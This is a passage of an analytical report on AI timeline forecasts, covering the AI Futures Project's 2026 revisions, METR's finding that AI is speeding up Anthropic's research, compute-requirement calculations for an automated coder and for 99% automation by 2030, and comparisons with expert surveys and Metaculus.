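Three months later Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. This time the main cause was a change in their estimates of the requirement. They cut their estimated doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4 months (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 months (Lifland) after METR's new task suite and three new models. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he thought an automated coder needs, at 80% success, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

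If ten doublings remain before a one-year horizon, and each takes a month and a half less, the date comes 15 months earlier at a steady pace. The shorter target removes another 1.6 doublings, or about six months. Together, the two changes roughly match the size of Kokotajlo's revision. In the group's model, each doubling takes less compute when horizons grow faster for the same growth in effective compute, and a shorter target takes fewer doublings, so both changes lower the compute requirement.

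The AI Futures Project also gave some weight to softer evidence. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, had reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release, and some AI company researchers whom the forecasters respected still expected automated research sooner than the forecasters did.

In August the AI Futures Project replaced most of its method for setting the requirement, but its dates hardly moved. It also changed what the dates mean, and they now assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Before that, its forecasters had not agreed on whether their forecasts allowed for governments slowing AI down. An earlier date in a forecast made since August may therefore partly reflect the new assumption, which matters more now that companies have begun to pause training.

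The largest revision of the year came on 10 November, when Lifland and colleagues all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. Lifland's previous median was about 2030, as quoted by thezvi. The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will match top experts in virtually all cognitive work by the end of 2027.

The forecasters' main reason was METR's investigation of Anthropic. If METR is right, AI is already speeding up progress there as much as it does five months later in the *AI 2027* scenario. This evidence came from outside their model and changed their estimate of how much AI speeds up research. They published quickly because they considered the subject urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to overturn the main conclusion.

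The size of the revision depends on two uncertain numbers: METR's 1.9-fold acceleration, which is a rise from about 15 to about 29 points a year in Anthropic's combined benchmark score, and the 80% of the extra speed that METR credits to AI. The group's figure for the speed-up from AI follows from them:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that METR's 95% interval for the 1.9x acceleration is 1.5x to 2.8x. Different assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions give accelerations from 1.1x to 2.9x. METR's figure of 80% for AI's share of the acceleration is a guess. With the same 80%, the speed-up from AI would be 1.08x if the acceleration were 1.1x, and about 2.5x if it were 2.9x. At 1.3x, the bottom of the range METR finds unsurprising, the speed-up from AI would be 1.24x, which is within the 1.15x to 1.3x that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted for the year,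 according to thezvi.

### How far to trust the present dates

Forecasts have been wrong in both directions. In 1999 Moravec moved his forecast for human-level AI from 2010 to 2040. Most forecasters now think Cotra's forecast of 2050 was much too late. The AI Futures Project later judged its first model's forecast too early and replaced the model with one that gave a date five years later. Within a year the project had returned to 2027, this time for a stronger milestone.

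The same group's checks on *AI 2027* show that a quantity can quickly go from behind its forecast to ahead of it. In a comment thread at Second Thoughts, a critic noted that the group had scored the speed-up from AI at only 17% of what the scenario predicted for that point, while overall progress was at 65% of the predicted pace. The critic thought the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction, which are weak evidence of practical ability. One of the scorers replied that revenue, then at 80% of the prediction, had since overtaken it.

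By August the AI Futures Project put overall progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. It explained that the speed-up from AI had scored badly partly because the project had lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping when the scenario began. In November it judged the speed-up to be five months ahead of the scenario. Some of this change must come from better measurement, since METR had spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and the earlier scores were the forecasters' own estimates. The low score for early 2026, the November figure, or both may be wrong.

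Forecasters have also been too confident. Cotra gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 10% chance that an automated coder would arrive by mid-2027. In November 2026, he expected a superhuman AI researcher, a more advanced milestone, in 2027.

Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research rightly criticised Cotra's model for treating core inputs, such as the rate of algorithmic progress, as fixed values instead of ranges that change over time. He also expected software to improve faster than she did. But the AI Futures Model already draws its inputs from ranges, and it gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that METR reported. Using ranges for the inputs can't correct wrong equations, which is why the 2025 error about diminishing returns remained until someone looked for it.

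The commentator behind thezvi has a different criticism of the latest revision. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing this pace for months, and that many forecasters were catching up with evidence they should have used earlier. If he is right, part of the November change was a delayed correction, and it would be wrong to extrapolate the speed of the revisions as if each one reflected a new acceleration.

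There is also evidence against the new dates. Naam finds that the length of real tasks AI could complete with 80% success inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. The November forecast uses benchmark scores from one company, while Naam's comparison uses work done inside another, so both sets of measurements could be accurate. If they are, scores are rising faster than the ability to do research work, and a date based on scores will be too early.

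## Do the estimates fall below the compute reachable by 2030?

If software keeps improving at about its recent pace, a training run of 1e29 FLOP in 2030 would probably be enough for an automated coder but probably not for 99% automation. Both answers are uncertain because the compute requirement and the rate of software progress are each uncertain by several orders of magnitude, while the plausible hardware for 2030 varies by less than two. A forecaster can compare required and available compute in 2020-equivalent FLOP, as Cotra and Davidson did, or measure the distance from today's models, as Kwa and the AI Futures Project do.

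### Counting from 2020

Comparing a 2030 training run with a requirement in 2020 terms means multiplying the run's FLOP by ten years of software gains. The 1.3x a year that Davidson assumed compounds to about 14x (1.3^10), while 3x a year compounds to about 59,000x and 10x a year to ten billion. The table compares the results with three requirements for AGI: the 3e29 FLOP that Kokotajlo put into Davidson's model, the 1e31 that Davidson tried as a low case, and Davidson's best guess of 1e36.

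| Software gain per year | Effective compute of a 1e29 FLOP run in 2030 | Against 3e29 | Against 1e31 | Against 1e36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.4e30 | 0.7 OOMs over | 0.9 OOMs short | 5.9 OOMs short |
| 3x | 6e33 | 4.3 OOMs over | 2.8 OOMs over | 2.2 OOMs short |
| 10x | 1e39 | 9.5 OOMs over | 8 OOMs over | 3 OOMs over |

The estimate of compute available in 2030 matters little here. Replacing 1e29 with the low estimate, 2e28, subtracts 0.7 OOMs from every entry, and using the high estimate, 1e30, adds 1 OOM. These substitutions change the answer only at 1.3x a year, and only for the two smaller requirements. Raising the rate from 1.3x to 10x a year moves every entry by almost nine OOMs.

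For 1e29 FLOP to be just enough, software must improve from 2020 to 2030 by 1.1x a year if the requirement is 3e29 FLOP, 1.6x a year if it is 1e31 FLOP, and 5x a year if it is 1e36 FLOP.

Grok 4 rules out some of the combinations in the table because it did not automate AI research. If software improved 10x a year, its training run was worth 5e31 FLOP in 2020 terms. That is more than either of the smaller requirements, so the surpluses of 8 and 9.5 OOMs are impossible. A requirement of 1e31 FLOP is compatible with Grok 4 only if software improved by less than about 7x a year, so very fast software progress implies a higher requirement.

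If AGI requires 1e36 FLOP, whether a 2030 training run could reach it depends on the rate of software progress. At rates from 3x to about 5.5x a year, the lower half of the defensible range, a 1e29 FLOP run in 2030 would fall between 2.2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) short of AGI and 0.4 OOMs over. Automating research takes less compute. On the most generous reading of Davidson's curve, AI can do every task in software and hardware research at 7e34 FLOP. The same run would then fall between 1.1 OOMs short and 1.6 OOMs over, which makes the odds of reaching that threshold close to even.

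Epoch AI made a much more modest forecast for the same hardware. In 2025 it projected training runs of 1e29 FLOP, extended the trends in benchmark scores to 2030, and predicted AI that could fix software issues, add features and solve difficult but well-defined scientific programming problems. For other sciences it predicted assistants like the coding tools of 2025, which would eventually make people 10% to 20% more productive at the tasks where they used them. It saw no particular reason for algorithmic progress to speed up. Part of the software forecast already looks slow, since by mid-2026 OpenAI's agents were completing many clearly specified tasks that take a person four to eight hours, although people often had to step in.

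### Counting from today's models

Measuring from today's models removes the first six years of software progress from the calculation. In Kwa's model, (uplift − 1) is a power of effective compute, so the distance to a milestone is

OOMs needed = (1/v) × log₁₀(future uplift − 1) − (1/v) × log₁₀(present uplift − 1)

With an uplift of 2x in August 2026, the last term is zero. An automated coder with a 20x uplift needs 1.28 × (1/v) OOMs, because log₁₀ 19 is 1.28. For 99% automation the uplift is 100x, which needs just under 2 × (1/v) OOMs, because log₁₀ 99 is just under 2.

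According to Kwa, software improves 5x a year and training compute grows 2.6x, so effective compute grows 13x, or 1.11 OOMs, a year. Over the roughly four years and four months from August 2026 to the end of 2030, that adds up to 4.8 OOMs. The dates in the table come from dividing the OOMs needed by 1.11.

| 1/v | 20x uplift (automated coder) | Date at 13x a year | 99% automation | Date at 13x a year |
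|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.9 OOMs | May 2028 | 3.0 OOMs | April 2029 |
| 2.85 | 3.6 OOMs | November 2029 | 5.7 OOMs | September 2031 |
| 4.2 | 5.4 OOMs | June 2031 | 8.4 OOMs | Early 2034 |

An automated coder fits within 4.8 orders of magnitude if 1/v is below about 3.8, which holds for all but the slowest sixth of Kwa's range. 99% automation fits within the same limit only if 1/v is below 2.4, which holds for only the fastest third.

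The starting uplift matters about as much as the steepness. At the middle steepness of 2.85, the automated coder is 5.6 OOMs away, out of reach by 2030, if programmer uplift today is 1.2x, the top of the range in METR's study. It is 2.3 OOMs away if Anthropic's staff were right in spring that the uplift was 4x.

This method gives a hardware estimate similar to those from the forecasts of power and chips. At 2.6x a year, training compute grows 63-fold by the end of 2030. If leading runs in late 2026 use between 6e26 and 3e27 FLOP, the largest run in 2030 would use between 4e28 and 2e29 FLOP, a range that includes Epoch AI's estimate of 1e29.

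### Feedback from automation and slower growth of compute

Assuming constant growth of 13x a year ignores the help AI gives to software research, the growing difficulty of finding improvements, and the slowdown in compute growth that most forecasters expect. Near the middle of Kwa's ranges, these effects roughly cancel. If software is still improving 5x a year in August 2026, Kwa's equations give software growth of about 4.4x a year until the end of the decade, because automation makes up for most of the growing difficulty. Compute growth then drops to about 2x a year around 2029 or 2030. Depending on when that drop comes, effective compute rises by 4.2 to 4.5 OOMs by the end of 2030, compared with 4.8 under constant growth.

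Feedback matters more at the optimistic end of the ranges. Software progress speeds up every year if 1/v is 1.5, β is 0.3 (so improvements get harder to find only slowly), and labour accounts for a third of the returns to research. The automated coder then arrives roughly 16 months after August 2026 instead of 21.

METR's investigation of Anthropic suggests stronger feedback than the middle of Kwa's ranges. If AI already makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast, as Lifland and colleagues infer, and the pace without this help is 13x a year, effective compute would be growing by 1.9 OOMs a year. Growth at that rate until the end of 2030 would add 8.2 OOMs, enough for everything in the table except 99% automation at the slowest setting.

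That conclusion depends heavily on one company's data. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that METR's team had some disagreements about the findings. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed with many of the conclusions but wrote that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. It is also unclear whether the faster pace is a trend or a single jump. As thezvi acknowledges, the released models alone fit a jump at Claude Mythos Preview with the old pace before and after it, and the scores show faster growth only when METR includes models that Anthropic has not released.

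It is also unclear what would stop the acceleration. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks, according to The Indian Express, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the possible ones. Anson Ho expects strong bottlenecks, even though his guess of 10x a year for software progress is among the higher ones. In Epoch AI's newsletter, he argues that models of runaway progress attribute gains from larger training runs to researchers, so automated researchers without larger runs would achieve less than those models predict. He thinks there is about a 15% chance that software improves by five orders of magnitude in a year once AI automates research.

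Slower hardware growth would cause less delay than slower software progress. If budgets stop growing at the end of 2028 and computing power per dollar then improves only 1.4x a year, as Nesov expects, training compute at the end of 2030 would be 3.4 times smaller than on Kwa's path, or about half an OOM. At the middle value of 1/v, this would delay the automated coder from November 2029 to about March 2030. Software progress would probably slow too, because companies test ideas on the same kind of hardware, and the delay would be longer if most software gains depend on ever larger runs. A year with no hardware or software progress would mean losing 1.1 OOMs.

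### From two ranges to a probability

A requirement and a supply that both span several OOMs cannot give a yes or no, but they can give a probability. If both are roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the chance that supply exceeds the requirement is

P = Φ((m_S − m_R) ÷ √(σ_S² + σ_R² − 2ρσ_Sσ_R))

Here m_S and m_R are the median supply and requirement in OOMs above today's models, σ_S and σ_R are the standard deviations of the two estimates, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a margin in standard deviations into a probability.

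The inputs below are illustrative. They roughly follow the ranges above, but nobody has measured them.

| Illustrative input | Automated coder | 99% automation |
|---|---|---|
| Median supply by the end of 2030 | 4.5 OOMs | 4.5 OOMs |
| Standard deviation of supply | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Median requirement | 3.6 OOMs | 5.7 OOMs |
| Standard deviation of the requirement | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Probability if errors are independent | 70% | 31% |
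| Probability if errors have a correlation of 0.5 | 76% | 26% |

For the automated coder, the compute reachable by 2030 exceeds the estimated requirement by 4.5 − 3.6 = 0.9 OOMs. If the errors in the two figures are independent, their combined standard deviation is √(1.0² + 1.4²) = 1.72 OOMs. The margin is then 0.52 standard deviations, which gives a probability of Φ(0.52) = 70% that the requirement falls below the reachable compute.

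The probability of an automated coder depends heavily on the median requirement. It rises to 93% if the median is 1.9 OOMs (a 1/v of 1.5) instead of 3.6, and falls to 30% if the median is 5.4 OOMs (a 1/v of 4.2). A forecast of 70% is therefore of little use to the reader without the median requirement behind it.

A bell curve also leaves out the possibility that no feasible amount of compute is enough, for example because AI needs an idea nobody has had or because practice tasks run out. A 10% chance of this, again only as an illustration, would multiply each result by 0.9 and lower 70% to 63%.

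### Errors that affect both sides

The correlation in the formula is there because requirement and supply are not separate measurements. The software rate affects both. Suppose a forecaster believes that AGI needs 1,000 times the effective compute of today's leading models, and that those models used 6e26 FLOP. If software improves by a factor of g each year, the requirement in 2020 terms is 6e29 × g^6, because six years of gains have already happened. A run of 1e29 FLOP in 2030 has an effective compute of 1e29 × g^10. Dividing one by the other gives

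surplus = g^4 ÷ 6

At 3x a year the surplus is 1.1 OOMs, and at 10x it is 3.2, a difference of 2.1 OOMs. Treating the requirement as a fixed number in 2020 terms would overstate that difference as 5.2 OOMs. Errors about the past cancel, so only errors about the next four years affect the surplus.

In Kwa's model, errors in the estimated growth of effective compute can cancel completely. If a forecaster calculates 1/v from how fast uplift is growing, a higher estimate of effective compute growth raises the compute required and the compute available in the same proportion, so the forecast date doesn't change. If the forecaster guesses 1/v separately, as Kwa did, the error changes the date.

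Estimates of feedback also depend on the software rate. Forecasters estimate how much software improves for each doubling of research effort by dividing past software progress by past growth in research. Ho points out that several of these estimates assumed software progress of 3x a year. At 10x, the same research effort appears to have produced about 2.1 times as many software doublings, which makes runaway progress look much more likely. Overestimating the software rate can therefore make current AI look more advanced and future progress look faster.

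Ho also notes that developers train their models to do well on the tests forecasters use, so benchmark scores may overstate both software progress and the ability of current models. He thinks this should lower estimates of progress only slightly, since models carry over some of what they learn to other work.

Agreement between forecasts is weaker evidence than it looks because the forecasts share inputs. Kwa took the parameter ranges for his METR model from other forecasting models and from asking colleagues. In November, Lifland and colleagues tried several simple extrapolations to a superhuman AI researcher. Extending the recent growth in research taste gave July or September 2027. Extending the speed-up that staff report gave mid-2028, and extending Anthropic's own figures for the share of work at each level of automation gave late 2027. A calculation of how much uplift each further ECI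 point brings gave July or December 2027, depending on how much AI was helping a year earlier. These dates are within a year of each other, but most of them start from measurements at a single company in the same few months, and most would be wrong if Anthropic's recent pace was a one-off gain from reinforcement learning.

### Published forecasts and surveys

In the AI Futures Project's August update, Brendan Halstead gives a 60% probability of an automated coder by January 2030, the closest published equivalent to the probability above. He also lowered the model's probability for January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%, although he thought its projections of data-centre spending were too low. With the illustrative inputs, ending the calculation in January 2030 cuts the median supply to about 3.6 OOMs, equal to the median requirement, and gives a probability of 50%, a little lower than Halstead's.

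Kwa's median of 2032 for 99% automation also fits the calculation, which puts the chance of reaching that milestone by the end of 2030 below 50%. He thinks any reasonable model will forecast superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress hits a wall or someone deliberately slows it. By a wall he means that compute and staff stop growing quickly around 2030, nobody finds a better design for AI models, and companies run out of new ways to turn money into better performance. In his model, the median date is later than 2036 only when diminishing returns are steep and automation is slow.

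Surveys of larger groups give later dates. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) describes a survey the Forecasting Research Institute ran among its panel of experts in April and May 2026. It defined AGI as AI that beats the top 10% of professionals at 90% of non-physical work for no more than five times what a person costs. The experts' median year was 2050. According to the institute's summary, this date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median respondent gave that an 80% chance. If half of that 80% falls before 2050, the panel gives AGI by then about a 40% chance. The institute's superforecasters, people with strong records on earlier questions, gave 2047.

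AI Impacts surveys researchers who have published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Its latest survey came out in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the researchers gave an even chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. The equivalent year was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. AI Impacts wrote to almost 20,000 researchers and analysed 1,580 replies. It thinks the sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the venues it drew its list from.

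In late July, the forecasts on Metaculus, a website where the public makes and updates predictions, were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". Each came from about 1,800 or 1,900 forecasters.

| Forecast | When made | Milestone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
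| Halstead, AI Futures Project | August 2026 | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030 |
| Kwa, METR | February 2026 | 99% automation | Median 2032 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts, as Portfolio reports | December 2024 | Every task, better and cheaper than people | 50% by 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, as Lee reports | April–May 2026 | 90% of non-physical work at top-10% level | Median 2050 |

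### Why the surveys give later dates

Part of the gap exists because the milestones differ. The surveys cover most or all human work, and AI Impacts includes physical work, which needs robots as well as a trained model. But the extra compute explains only a few years of the gap. On Davidson's curve, going from half of research tasks to all cognitive tasks takes about 3.4 OOMs more compute, which is three years of growth at 13x a year, or a little over five at a third of that rate. Adding five years to a date around 2030 gives about 2035, and the survey dates are about a decade after that.

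Cost limits and the time needed for recognition also push some forecasts later. The Forecasting Research Institute included a cost limit in its definition of AGI, and it asked when most of its panel would agree that AGI exists, which could be a while after a company had built it. Lee points out that the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review from the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI at all, so nobody will be able to score the prediction fairly next year.

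Researchers' answers also depend heavily on how the question is worded. When AI Impacts asked about automating all occupations instead of doing all tasks, the date for an even chance moved from 2042 to 2098. A system that does every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every occupation, so the 56-year gap comes largely from the wording, though AI Impacts says the reason is unclear. This gap is larger than the one between the researchers and Kwa, which is a good reason not to treat either year as a careful estimate.

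The remaining disagreement is about whether compute is the right thing to measure. Kwa's model and the AI Futures Project's model both assume that enough effective compute produces the milestone and that nobody deliberately slows development. Survey respondents may reject either assumption. For example, a respondent could accept that the table of OOMs is right if current methods don't stall, and still choose 2050 because they think those methods probably will stall and the next idea will take decades.

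Recent progress favours the faster forecasts. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but their six-month predictions held up well if read as six to 18 months. Todd argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, so the result supports his earlier view, but he also counts his own forecasts as too slow. These results are a reason to move the surveys' dates earlier, particularly the superforecasters' 2047. Eighteen months of progress cannot show how much earlier, because the respondents mostly disagree with Kwa about what happens after 2030.
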